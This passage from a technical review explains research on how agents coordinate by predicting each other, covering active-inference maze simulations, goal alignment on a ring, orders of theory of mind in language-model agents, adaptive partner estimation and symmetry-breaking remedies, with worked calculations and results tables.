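3. It scores 25 possible plans, each of which covers both agents' moves.
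4. It picks a plan at random, favouring those with better scores, and makes its own next move.

That move is new evidence for the partner, whose next move is new evidence for the agent.

The evidence depends on distance. If d_red and d_blue are the straight-line distances from an agent's position to the two buttons, the position's score for red is:

score(red) = d_blue / (d_red + d_blue)

At the centre, both colours score 0.5. A position three times as far from blue as from red scores 0.75 for red. The model scores a joint goal by multiplying the two agents' scores for their respective buttons. It also scales the scores down when an agent starts out confident, so the agent relies less on what it sees.

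### How an agent scores a plan

As in the work by Pitliya and colleagues, an agent prefers plans with low expected free energy, G. Maisto and colleagues write it as the sum of two terms for each future step:

G = D(Q(o) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

Here o is an observation and s is the state of the maze, including the joint goal.

- The first term, *risk*, measures how far the observations the agent predicts, Q(o), differ from those it prefers, P(o). A plan that will probably end in a win has low risk.
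- The second term, *ambiguity*, is the average entropy of the observations in the states the agent expects to reach. It is high when an agent would still not know what to expect even if it knew the true state.

This quantity equals the one in the earlier formula, which rewarded an agent directly for what it would learn. In the 2022 preprint, both terms have minus signs, which would make the agents prefer the worst plans, but the journal version corrects the signs.

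The ambiguity term favours positions that reveal an agent's goal. At the centre, an agent's position is equally consistent with red and blue, which gives an entropy of 0.69. On the outer route, the last position before the red button gives red a probability of 0.75 and blue 0.25, which lowers the entropy to 0.56.

### Two agents without a leader

In the first simulation, each agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to "both red", 0.5 to "both blue" and zero to the mismatched goals. They know they have to match, but not on which colour. The plan where both go straight to red ties for the best score with the plan where both go straight to blue. Each agent chooses between the two at random, so the pair succeeds about half the time.

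Each agent then carries its belief over to the next trial, capped at 0.7 so that the agent can still revise it. Over 100 runs, the success rate rose from 50 per cent to above 90 per cent within a few trials. The preprint describes performance as nearly perfect once the agents have settled on a colour.

Maisto and colleagues also measured how far apart the agents' beliefs were, using the KL divergence introduced in the previous section. It started low, rose for a few trials and then fell. The low values at the beginning and end mean different things:

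| | First agent's belief in red | Second agent's belief in red | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaning different ways | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Both settled on red | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A pair can therefore have identical beliefs without having chosen anything.

Chance determines which colour a pair settles on. But once both agents have pressed red, they both expect red in the next trial, so they are likely to press it again. The same thing happened in the repeated lever game described earlier. Because the two buttons are equally good, the simulation does not test whether a pair would find the better of two goals, or abandon a worse one it had chosen by accident.

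To test whether a pair could recover from disagreement, Maisto and colleagues ran a longer, 100-trial simulation and occasionally reversed one agent's belief, setting it to 0.7 for the other colour. The pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again. Until then it failed because the agents held opposite beliefs with some confidence, and each acted on its own belief. When both were still undecided, one could follow the other. In this model, the strength of an agent's belief determines whether it leads or follows, so modellers don't have to set a susceptibility parameter in advance.

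The agents also learn after each trial whether they won, so they might have learned to match from this feedback alone. Maisto and colleagues tested this by making the agents' positions uninformative about their goals. The success rate dropped drastically, and the agents kept switching between red and blue without settling. After a loss, the agents cannot tell from the feedback which of them should change, and if both change, they fail again. Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving feedback more weight could have improved the result, so the control does not show that inference is the only way to succeed.

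Even when positions are informative, much of the evidence comes too late to help in the current trial. An agent that goes straight through the centre reveals its choice only with its last move. If both agents make that move at the same time, neither can respond until the next trial. This helps explain why the pairs start at 50 per cent, although they can watch each other from the beginning.

### A leader who makes its goal clear

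In the second simulation, one agent, the leader, knows that the correct button is red. The follower knows only that they must match. The leader's fastest route to red is through the centre, but on that route the follower can't tell which button the leader is heading for until its last move. The outer route takes two more moves but reveals the leader's target much earlier.

The short route is *efficient* because it reaches the goal with the least effort. The outer route is *legible* because an observer can quickly tell which goal it serves. An action can be one without the other. In Shen and colleagues' study, for example, an agent on the shortest path to the red goal had to walk past the green one, which misled its helper.

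The table shows how a follower's belief in red would change along each route. The calculation assumes that neighbouring positions are one unit apart, treats the distance scores as likelihoods, and ignores noise. The follower starts at 0.5 and moves to the centre, where its own position favours neither colour.

| Leader's moves so far | Short route | Outer route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
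| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 (at the button) | 0.84 |
| 4 | – | 0.94 |
| 5 | – | 1 (at the button) |

The follower reaches the centre after two moves. If the leader takes the short route, the follower has to guess at that point, but if the leader goes round the outside, the follower already has some evidence and can wait for more. After two more moves by the leader, the follower's belief in red is 0.94.

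In Maisto and colleagues' simulated example, the pair failed in the first two of 30 trials and succeeded in the other 28 (93 per cent). Over 100 repetitions, the success rate rose from trial to trial, but they give the averages only as a graph. The leader strongly favoured the outer route in the first five trials and became more likely to take the short route from about the tenth. The follower took the short route almost every time.

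This change makes sense because a legible route helps less when the follower is already fairly sure. If the follower starts with a belief of 0.95 in red, the first four moves of the outer route raise it only to about 0.997, and the leader still has to make two extra moves.

When Maisto and colleagues removed the ambiguity term from the score, the leader chose the outer route less often, and the pair took longer to agree and to succeed. The term therefore speeds up coordination, but the pair can still improve without it. Maisto and colleagues also cite an experiment with people in a similar maze, where leaders tended to take the short route only when they had little reason to think their partner was uncertain. The simulated leader shows the same general pattern.

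Legibility can make a goal easier to predict but the movement itself harder to predict. An observer who already knows that the leader wants red would expect it to take the short route and be surprised by the detour, while one who doesn't know the goal would learn it sooner from the detour than from the short route.

The leader signals without a separate model of what the follower believes. It starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 each to "both red" and "I press red and my partner presses blue". It knows its own button, so it is uncertain only about the follower, and it signals to reduce that uncertainty. If someone had already told the follower the answer, the leader would keep signalling unnecessarily until the follower's behaviour changed the leader's belief.

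### What the maze makes easy

Pitliya and colleagues object that the model assumes both agents have the same goal and uses a carefully tailored link between location and goal. The second objection is more serious because the method depends on the evidence this link provides. In a kitchen, a cook standing by the plates could be making either soup, so the agents would need another way to relate behaviour to goals, such as the likelihoods discussed earlier.

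Distance can be misleading even in the maze. Maisto and colleagues describe the agents as expecting each other to act efficiently, but the formula ignores walls and the direction of movement, so an agent that has just turned away from the red button would still seem to favour red. They chose the formula because it is sufficient for this maze, and note that a more complex measure could include direction.

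On the first objection, the model can represent agents with different jobs, since two of its joint goals involve pressing different buttons. A designer could reward one of those combinations instead. But the simulations test only matching, so they don't show whether agents could divide a task.

The number of joint goals grows quickly with the size of the team. With two buttons, two agents have four possible joint goals and ten agents have 1,024. Each agent must also track everyone's position, so with 21 positions the model has 1,764 combinations of positions and joint goals for two agents and 74,088 for three. Maisto and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group could keep a belief about the average member instead of one about each member, but they have not tested this.

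*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to teams of robots. Each robot holds a belief about which valid assignment of goals the team is carrying out, and moves in ways that influence the others' beliefs. Considering only valid assignments leaves fewer possibilities. If five robots must go to five different places, there are 120 assignments, compared with 3,125 if robots could go to the same place.

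### When agreement is misleading

Agents that watch each other can become more confident about their goal without learning anything new about it. Suppose two cooks can't see the order, and one happens to wander towards the onions. The other infers that the order is onion soup and picks up an onion, which the first cook takes as confirmation. Both may now be confident about the wrong order, although their only evidence was the first cook's chance movement.

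This error can occur in the maze model because the model multiplies the scores for the two positions as if they were independent. An agent also counts its own position as evidence, so a step towards red can raise its belief in red. This is useful when both colours are equally good, because any small imbalance helps the pair settle, but it is a problem when one goal is correct and neither agent knows which.

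Agents do not necessarily benefit from telling each other what they believe. *Belief sharing* (2024) found that simulated agents that simply shared their updated beliefs could form echo chambers, in which they reinforced each other's biases. They could also develop self-doubt, discounting their own observations in favour of a shared but incorrect belief.

Suppose two agents start undecided, and each makes an independent observation that favours red by 2 to 1. Together, the observations favour red by 4 to 1, and the agents reach these odds after sharing their beliefs once. But if they share their updated beliefs and treat them as further evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and after another exchange to 256 to 1, even though neither agent has observed anything more.

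*Belief sharing* recommends that agents share the likelihoods of their observations instead, so that each observation counts once. Pitliya and colleagues point out that this requires both agents to describe the world using the same possible states and kinds of observation. It also requires a way to communicate, which the two cooks do not have.

### Giving up private goals

In the maze, the agents can succeed at either goal they are considering. In other cases, partners may share some goals but also have some of their own. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) studied what happens when such agents concentrate on the goals they share.

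The two agents move around a ring of 60 cells without knowing where they are on it. Each can detect a simple chemical signal and can see exactly how far away its partner is and which way the partner moves. One agent is strong, with a signal sensitivity of 0.99, and the other is weak, with a sensitivity of 0.05. Each agent has two equally attractive targets, one shared with its partner and one private.

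An agent adjusts the strength of its desires, written b, as follows:

b_own = b_shared + (1 − γ) b_private

The alignment parameter γ sets how far the agent gives up its private target. At γ = 0, the agent prefers both targets equally, and at γ = 1 it prefers only the shared one. The paper's text mistakenly gives γ = 0 for both cases, but the simulation settings show that full alignment is γ = 1.

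γ has a stronger effect than the formula suggests because the model applies a softmax to desires. Suppose both targets start with a strength of 4. At γ = 0.5, the private target's strength falls to 2, and the agent wants the shared target about 7.4 (e²) times as much as the private one. Kaufmann and colleagues tested only γ = 0 and γ = 1.

The agent applies the same formula to its partner's desires, so it also assumes that the partner has given up its own private target. Kaufmann and colleagues call this a "leap of faith".

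Unusually, the weak agent in this model uses theory of mind to work out its own position, by watching the strong agent. For example, if the weak agent is five cells ahead of its partner, which has stopped at cell 30, the weak agent must be at cell 35. A second parameter, α, limits how much an agent trusts such inferences, by replacing each probability q with αq + (1 − α)/60. At α = 0, the partner's behaviour has no effect. At 0.2, the value for the weak agent, even a certain inference favours one cell over another by only 16 to 1. The strong agent always has α = 0, so it ignores its partner's confusing movements.

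Kaufmann and colleagues tried all four combinations of theory of mind and goal alignment, with 180 runs of each.

| Condition | Strong agent | Weak agent | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Finds one of its targets quickly and accurately | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| Theory of mind only | Same settings as in the baseline | Faster than in the baseline | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Favours the shared target | Favours the shared target, but slower than with theory of mind only | Better |
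| Both | Favours the shared target | Clear improvement, with one sharp belief about its position | Best |

The two abilities help in combination because alignment makes the strong agent easier to interpret. Suppose the strong agent's private target is at cell 15 and the shared target is at cell 30. Without alignment, a weak agent five cells ahead of a stationary strong agent could be at cell 20 or cell 35, so its belief about its own position has two sharp peaks. With alignment, the weak agent can rule out cell 20.

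This is better evidence for the value of the combination than of alignment itself. The system's score depends on how close agents get to the common target. Without alignment, agents chose their private targets about half the time, so making them give up those targets improves the score almost by definition. The theory-of-mind result is more informative because it shows that a weak agent can get better at reaching its own targets without the system improving. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the simulations as exploratory.

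They also note that alignment can fail to help, or even do harm. If the agents share all their targets, neither has private ones to give up, so alignment makes neither agent easier to interpret. In the maze, for example, both agents would accept either the red or the blue button, so no value of γ could settle which one they pursue. Alignment would also be harder to justify if an agent's private target were worth more to it than the shared one, as can happen when partners' interests differ.

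### Knowing which goals are shared

Kaufmann and colleagues assign the agents on the ring a common target and assume that each agent knows which targets are shared and which are private, so the agents do not have to discover their shared goal. They say that alignment emerges from the interaction between agents and not from outside incentives, but in these simulations they also set γ themselves. The results therefore show what two agents gain from already sharing a goal. Kaufmann and colleagues leave the question of how shared goals might emerge for future work.

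Two capable agents could probably identify a shared target by watching each other. Suppose they repeat the task and each chooses at random between its two targets in every round. An agent then has a 50 per cent chance of seeing its partner at the shared target in any one round, and about a 97 per cent chance of seeing it there at least once in five rounds. If the agent recognises that target as one of its own, it has found a goal they share.

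This would be much harder for the pair in the study. The weak agent wanders almost at random until it knows where it is, so its movements reveal little about its goal. It can see when the strong agent stops, but not where on the ring. In one run with both abilities, the strong agent found its position after about 25 to 50 steps. The weak agent needed about 150, even though it knew from the start which target they shared.

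An agent may misidentify the shared target. Suppose each agent independently identifies it with probability r and then gives up its other target. Both will choose the shared target with probability r², which is 64 per cent at r = 0.8 and 25 per cent at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, they do no better than if each had kept both targets and chosen between them at random. An agent that has given up the shared target will also keep missing its partner until it reconsiders, whereas agents that choose at random may meet in the next round.

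Theory of mind can make such a mistake harder to notice. Suppose the strong agent wrongly treats its private target at cell 15 as the shared one and stops there. The weak agent is at cell 20 but assumes its partner has stopped at the real shared target, cell 30. It therefore concludes that it is at cell 35 and moves back five cells. It now believes it is at cell 30, but it has joined its partner at the partner's private target, cell 15. Its weak sense of the chemical signal is unlikely to correct the mistake soon. Anyone who checked only whether the agents ended up in the same place would count this as successful alignment.

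## Predicting a partner who is also predicting

On the ring, the weak agent watches the strong one, but the strong one ignores it. When partners predict each other, each one's best action depends on what the other expects it to do. The two robots in the corridor kept blocking each other because each expected the other to continue straight.

### Orders of theory of mind

The *order* of an agent's theory of mind is the number of levels of "I think that you think" it reasons through. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define it recursively. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the situation s and picks the action a with the highest expected reward Q:

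a₀ = argmax Q(s, a)

An agent of any higher order k assumes that its partner is of order k − 1. It works out what such a partner would do, written b, and picks the best response:

b = the action an agent of order k − 1 would take in the partner's position

a_k = argmax Q(s, b, a)

An order-1 agent therefore assumes that its partner does not reason about it. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is an order-1 agent.

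In Mu and colleagues' simplest test, two agents repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. They score 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Each agent remembers only its partner's last choice. Suppose both have just chosen B:

| Order | What it expects its partner to do | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction; it responds to the partner's last choice, B | A |
| 1 | Pick A | B |
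| 2 | Pick B | A |

An order-0 agent and an order-2 agent both pick A, then both pick B, and collide in every round. Two order-1 agents also collide every time, because each keeps its choice and expects the other to switch. An order-1 agent succeeds with an order-0 or order-2 partner, and the pair then has no reason to change. Mu and colleagues call agents "aligned" when their orders are one apart, so two agents of the same order are misaligned by their definition.

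An agent can be wrong about how its partner reasons and still predict its action. When an order-1 agent plays an order-2 agent, the order-1 agent thinks its partner is order 0. It correctly predicts that the partner will pick A, but is wrong about why. With two options, success depends only on one agent's order being even and the other's odd, so an order-0 agent would do as well with an order-3 partner as with an order-1 partner.

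### Results with fixed orders

Mu and colleagues built agents on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent first predicted its partner's action and then chose its own. They ran each pairing 30 times. The choice game lasted 15 rounds, and in a second version agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option. In two grid tasks, the agents had to reach separate goals without blocking each other. In Overcooked, they had to cook and deliver an onion soup. The table gives the range of average results.

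| Task | Orders one apart | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice game, one-round memory | 75 points | 0 points |
| Choice game, running counts | 75 points | 0 to 22 points |
| Wider grid (limit 30 steps) | 6 steps | 23 to 30 steps |
| Narrow grid (limit 30 steps) | 7 to 8 steps | 30 steps |
| Overcooked (limit 100 steps) | 44 to 51 steps | 84 to 100 steps |

A failed run is counted as taking the full time limit, so most of the long times come from pairs that never finished. The differences are large, but the test conditions made large differences more likely. Each choice game began with a collision, the kitchen was fully symmetric, and the model ran at a low *temperature*, which makes its choices less random.

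Two agents tossing coins would average 37.5 points in the choice game, so agents with mismatched reasoning did worse than chance. If the agents tossed coins only after a collision and otherwise repeated their last choice, they would lose about one round on average and score 70. The game therefore shows how recursive prediction can go wrong, but agents can do well in it without theory of mind.

### Estimating the partner's order

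An agent rarely knows its partner's order in advance, so Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that estimates it:

1. Keep three hypothetical partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and work out what each would do next.
2. Choose one of these predictions and make the best response to it.
3. Watch what the real partner does, and record a mistake for every hypothetical partner that would have acted differently.

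The researchers tried two rules for choosing the prediction. *Follow-the-Leader* uses the hypothetical partner that has made the fewest mistakes so far. *Hedge* starts each partner with a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after each mistake, and picks a partner at random with probability proportional to its weight. If orders 0 and 2 have each made one mistake and order 1 has made none, Hedge picks order 1 with a probability of 0.58.

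In an Overcooked example, the agent learned nothing about its partner for four steps because the cooks were not in each other's way. At step 5, both approached the pot. An order-0 partner tried to enter the same square as the agent, while an order-1 partner expected the agent to move there and stayed where it was. At the next step, the agent gave way to the order-0 partner but went ahead of the order-1 partner.

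The table gives average results for both rules, combining the two starting positions. The choice game is the version with one-round memory.

| Partner | Choice game, points (Leader / Hedge) | Narrow grid, steps (Leader / Hedge) | Overcooked, steps (Leader / Hedge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 / 73 | 7.3 / 8.7 | 44 / 47 |
| Order 1 | 70 / 70 | 9.9 / 10.0 | 52 / 55 |
| Order 2 | 75 / 73 | 7.9 / 8.8 | 46 / 47 |
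| Another adaptive agent with the same rule | 0 / 68 | 27.2 / 8.6 | 51 / 51 |

With partners of fixed order, both rules did nearly as well as an agent that had the right order from the start. Follow-the-Leader lost only the first round with an order-1 partner, because it began by assuming order 0.

Mu and colleagues also tested the agents in Overcooked with a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Across a mix of partners, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed order. The reinforcement-learning agent also averaged 49, so an agent can adapt this well to different partners without estimating their order.

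### When both agents adapt

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored nothing in the choice game. The formulas explain this score if both agents break ties in favour of the lowest order. Both have chosen B before the first round.

| Round | Mistakes so far (orders 0, 1, 2) | Each assumes its partner is | Each expects | Both pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Order 0 | A | B |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | Order 1 | B | A |
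| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Order 0 | B | A |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2 | Order 1 | A | B |

The cycle then repeats. Each agent revises its estimate correctly in light of the last round, but its partner makes the same revision at the same time, so both are always wrong. Hedge agents can break the cycle because their random draws can differ, which happens with probability 4/9 in the first round. Their average score of 68 means that a pair lost about 1.4 rounds before settling.

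Both rules have a proven limit on their *regret*, the extra mistakes an agent makes compared with relying on the best hypothetical partner throughout. Over T rounds with N hypothetical partners, Hedge's regret grows no faster than √(T log N), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Follow-the-Leader has a tighter limit, proportional to log T, but only in stable conditions. Hedge's limit depends on setting the penalty for mistakes to suit the length of the game. Mu and colleagues' fixed penalty is close to ideal for 15 rounds but would not give the same guarantee in a very long game.

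These guarantees mean little when the partner adapts. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) points out that regret is usually measured as if the partner would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. Measured this way, an agent in the cycle above that always assumed its partner was order 1 would appear to make seven mistakes in 15 rounds. But that agent would have acted as an order-2 agent, its partner would have adjusted to it, and the pair would have scored all 75 points.

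Loftin and Oliehoek prove that no learning method can reliably cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if the partner would eventually match any option the learner stuck to. This is because the learner may not know how long to persist. Suppose Bob responds to whichever option Alice has chosen most often. If she has chosen the first option 1,000 times, she must choose the second more than 1,000 times before he follows. A partner who knows her learning method can always hold out slightly longer than she is likely to persist.

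In a game with N options and a maximum of 1 point per round, such a partner can reduce Alice's score by almost ½((N − 2)/N)² points per round, or about 0.06 with three options and 0.32 with ten. The proof allows Bob to be designed specifically to defeat Alice, and in some cases he would need a strategy that no computer could run, so it does not imply that Alice will fail with ordinary partners. It does show that a designer has to assume something about how the partner adapts.

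### When the order matters less

Mu and colleagues expected the partner's order to matter less when several actions would fit and when agents choose less consistently. They added a third option to the choice game and raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. With these changes, in the version with one-round memory, pairs with misaligned orders scored 41 to 66 points and aligned pairs scored 47 to 74. Random choice would average 50.

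These results support the expectation, but Mu and colleagues changed both conditions at once, so the effect of each is unclear. Orders 1 and 2 did particularly badly in one arrangement, scoring 47 points. In that arrangement, an order-1 agent that expects A can choose either B or C, and an order-2 agent has to guess which.

Deeper reasoning was also of limited use in a simulation in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014). Agents of orders 0 to 4 repeatedly played a game in which two partners want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. An agent of order 2 or above learned which lower order best fitted its partner, much as Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent does.

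Two order-0 agents failed to coordinate, as did two order-1 agents, but two order-2 agents succeeded. One order-2 agent came to treat its partner as order 0, and the other came to treat its partner as order 1. Both were wrong, but as a result they behaved like agents of different orders. Randomness in their choices probably created the first difference between them. Orders above 2 brought no further benefit in this game, although they did in a competitive one.

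Devaine and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of order 0 is somewhat arbitrary, and every higher order depends on it. If an order-0 cook has two equally good actions, an order-1 cook cannot predict which one it will take, and adding more levels of reasoning cannot resolve this.

### Learning to lead

Two adaptive partners can also fail by waiting for each other. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, saw this in a manufacturing game where two agents can build an object in five ways and must settle on one. When all five were equally valuable, agents trained with an earlier method scored about 88 on a normalised scale with partners that always built it the same way, but only 9 with adaptive partners. The agents kept making non-committal moves, each waiting for the other to choose.

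Sriraman and colleagues trained their agent with some partners who followed a single convention and others who could adapt to several, but never all. The agent learned to try a valuable convention first and see whether its partner followed. When the five conventions differed in value, it scored 54 with adaptive partners, while the best earlier method scored 14. But trying conventions takes time. In a simpler matching game, the agent took three to six steps to give in to a partner who could not change, while most of the other agents took one to three.

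*NestRL* trains leaders and followers in stages. Its order-1 agents practise with partners who each stick to one recipe, and learn to wait and follow. Its order-2 agent then practises with the order-1 agents and learns to go first. In tests with unfamiliar order-1 partners, the order-2 agent committed to a recipe first in 80 per cent of episodes, and when it did, its partner adopted that recipe 84 per cent of the time.

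The pair succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes, compared with 63 per cent when the same design had practised only with partners who never changed recipe. Five other designs also improved with the staged training. In a study with 25 people, the order-2 agent and its human partner delivered a dish in 80 per cent of episodes, compared with 52 per cent for an agent trained with an earlier method.

These agents succeed because their partners are willing to follow. Two order-2 agents might both try to lead. If each chose one of three recipes at random, they would start on the same one only a third of the time, and otherwise one would have to give way. Agents trained to lead would therefore still need some way to determine which of them leads.

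### Other ways to break the symmetry

Randomness can lead identical agents to choose different targets, but it cannot guarantee that they will. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that if two agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the probability that they pick different ones is at most 1 − 1/K. That limit is 1/2 for two targets and 7/8 for eight. To divide eight targets in four steps without a collision, the agents must pick different targets when eight, six, four and two remain. The probability of this is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27.

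*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes a similar case for randomness in larger groups sharing a limited resource. Agents that randomise independently produce a predictable level of overload, whereas agents that reason alike from the same history tend to act together and overload it more often.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) compared several remedies using a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The results table covers copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting at the same time, with 20 or 30 runs per row.

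| What the researchers added | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| An instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| An instruction to vary the timing | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule that even-numbered agents take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.73 |

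One round of messages barely helped, probably because identical agents can all announce the same plan. With three rounds, the agents could see the clash and revise their plans before acting. The numbering rule produced the most meals, but someone has to give it to the agents beforehand. Random timing needs no numbering, but it wasted many turns.

The instruction to consider the others prevented deadlock nearly as well as the fixed rule did, which seems to conflict with the failures of Mu and colleagues' matched pairs. The difference may be due to the task. At the table, a single agent that holds back can leave a fork free for its neighbour, so the agents do not need to predict each other accurately as long as they do not all act alike.

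Prediction is less helpful when the agents must choose the same thing. Yuan and colleagues tested two copies of a language model that had to take eight targets within ten steps. Depending on the episode, the agents had to divide the targets, select each one together, or do a mixture of both. Each agent had a public role, such as leader or follower. The table shows the percentage of 150 episodes in which they took every target.

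| Instructions to the agents | Divide | Match | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 41 | 97 | 57 |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73 | 87 | 54 |
| Predict the partner, with added guidance on roles and tasks | 89 | 69 | 79 |
| Use the roles and tasks directly, without predicting | 99 | 100 | 99 |

Predicting the partner helped the agents divide targets but made them worse at matching. When several targets were equally attractive, each agent broke the tie on its own, and the two predictions could differ. Role labels alone did not help, because "leader" does not specify which targets belong to the leader. In a preliminary test with the model's randomness turned off, agents with role labels but no further guidance never divided all the targets.

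The last method works because both agents first decide whether a target needs one or both of them, then use their roles to determine who does what. However, their instructions also include a standard order for considering the targets. The agents therefore divide the work themselves but still rely on a shared convention, which agents from different developers might lack.

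## Partner prediction in teams of language-model agents

Developers can get a language-model agent to predict its partner by telling it to, as Yuan and colleagues did. The model already has general knowledge of how people and programs behave, so it needs no planner, list of goals or pool of training partners. It is less clear whether these predictions improve the team's performance.

### Two ways to add prediction

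A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a description of the task and the current situation, and the model replies with some reasoning and its next action. To add prediction, the developer asks the model to name the partner's next action before choosing its own. The model writes its reply piece by piece, so its choice can depend on the forecast it has just written. This basic version doesn't check whether the forecast was right.

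The other way is to store guesses about the partner and test them. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent chose among three ready-made descriptions of its partner, whereas Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had the language model GPT-4 write its own. Their agent repeats five steps:

1. Write a hypothesis about the partner's strategy in ordinary language, based on what has happened so far.
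2. Use the new hypothesis and the five best earlier ones to make separate predictions of what the partner will do.
3. Compare each prediction with what the partner does, and adjust the value of the hypothesis behind it.
4. Show the model the best hypotheses when it writes the next one, so that it can refine them.
5. Plan around the best hypothesis whose value is at least 0.7, or around the newest if none qualifies.

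The value V of a hypothesis changes by a simple rule:

V_new = V + 0.3 (r − V)

Here r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. Even a hypothesis at the maximum of 1 drops to 0.4 after one mistake. The agent therefore reacts quickly when its partner changes strategy, but a single unusual action can also make it set aside a good hypothesis, much as with Pöppel and colleagues' softened beliefs.

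Cross and colleagues tested the agent in a divided kitchen where one side is closer to the tomatoes and the other to the serving point. Its partners ranged from skilled cooks to one that did nothing useful. The agent scored higher than every comparison agent with each partner, and the comparison agents included a version of the same design without the partner hypotheses. Its advantage was clearest with competent partners. The other language-model agents did fairly well with the useless partner because they could ignore it and cook alone. Each score is an average of only five episodes.

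The researchers tested which steps mattered by removing some of them in a two-player game based on rock, paper, scissors. Asking the model for a hypothesis and a plan separately worked better than asking for everything at once, and scoring the hypotheses improved results further. Without scoring, GPT-4 found the right hypothesis only some of the time. Because these tests used a competitive game, it is unclear how much the scoring contributed in the kitchen. GPT-4 also did much better with the procedure than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 70B.

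### Seeing, sharing and predicting

An agent that predicts its partner well often also has good information about that partner, so it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the information helps. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated the two in 1,000 household tasks from PARTNR, a benchmark set in simulated homes with several rooms. One task is to clear the plates from the dining room. A language model controls both agents, one playing a robot and the other a person. Only the "person" can clean, fill and pour things or switch them on and off. Both agents know the layout of the home but have to find the objects, and they cannot message each other.

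The researchers switched three factors on and off independently:

- *Seeing the partner's state.* When the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as picking up an apple. It also learns which objects its partner can currently see.
- *Sharing object knowledge.* When the agents are in the same room, they pool everything they know about where objects are. The pooled record does not show which agent found or moved an object.
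- *Predicting the next action.* Each time an agent plans, it reasons about both agents, names its partner's next action and then chooses its own.

This gives eight combinations, which they ran with four models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without prediction and then with it.

| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
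|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Shared object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the average change across all 16 was a drop of 3.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of two points, including the one increase, could easily be due to chance, but the overall pattern is much harder to explain that way. DeepSeek's largest drop, 7.1 points, is almost four times its standard error.

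The two kinds of information were more useful. The next table shows their effects without prediction. Wasted effort is the percentage of actions that moved things unnecessarily, and the second number is the average episode length in simulator steps.

| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B (compressed) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62%, 4,214 | 39%, 3,056 | 44%, 4,118 | 38%, 3,857 |
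| Shared object knowledge | 70%, 4,914 | 43%, 3,041 | 38%, 3,081 | 35%, 2,951 |
| Partner's state | 59%, 4,022 | 37%, 3,425 | 33%, 3,193 | 28%, 3,112 |
| Both | 59%, 3,781 | 37%, 3,095 | 33%, 2,911 | 28%, 2,794 |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every model, because an agent that can see its partner carrying a plate has no reason to look for that plate. Sharing object knowledge mainly saved time, shortening episodes by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek, but it made the smallest Llama model worse on every measure. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that this model could not connect unexplained changes in its record to its partner's actions. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the finding that the same knowledge did no harm when the model could also see its partner.

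In a further test, the two Llama models had complete knowledge of every object in the home. Episodes became 43 per cent shorter, but 86 to 94 per cent of the wasted effort remained. Most of the duplicated work therefore came from poor coordination rather than from not knowing where objects were.

### Recognition and anticipation

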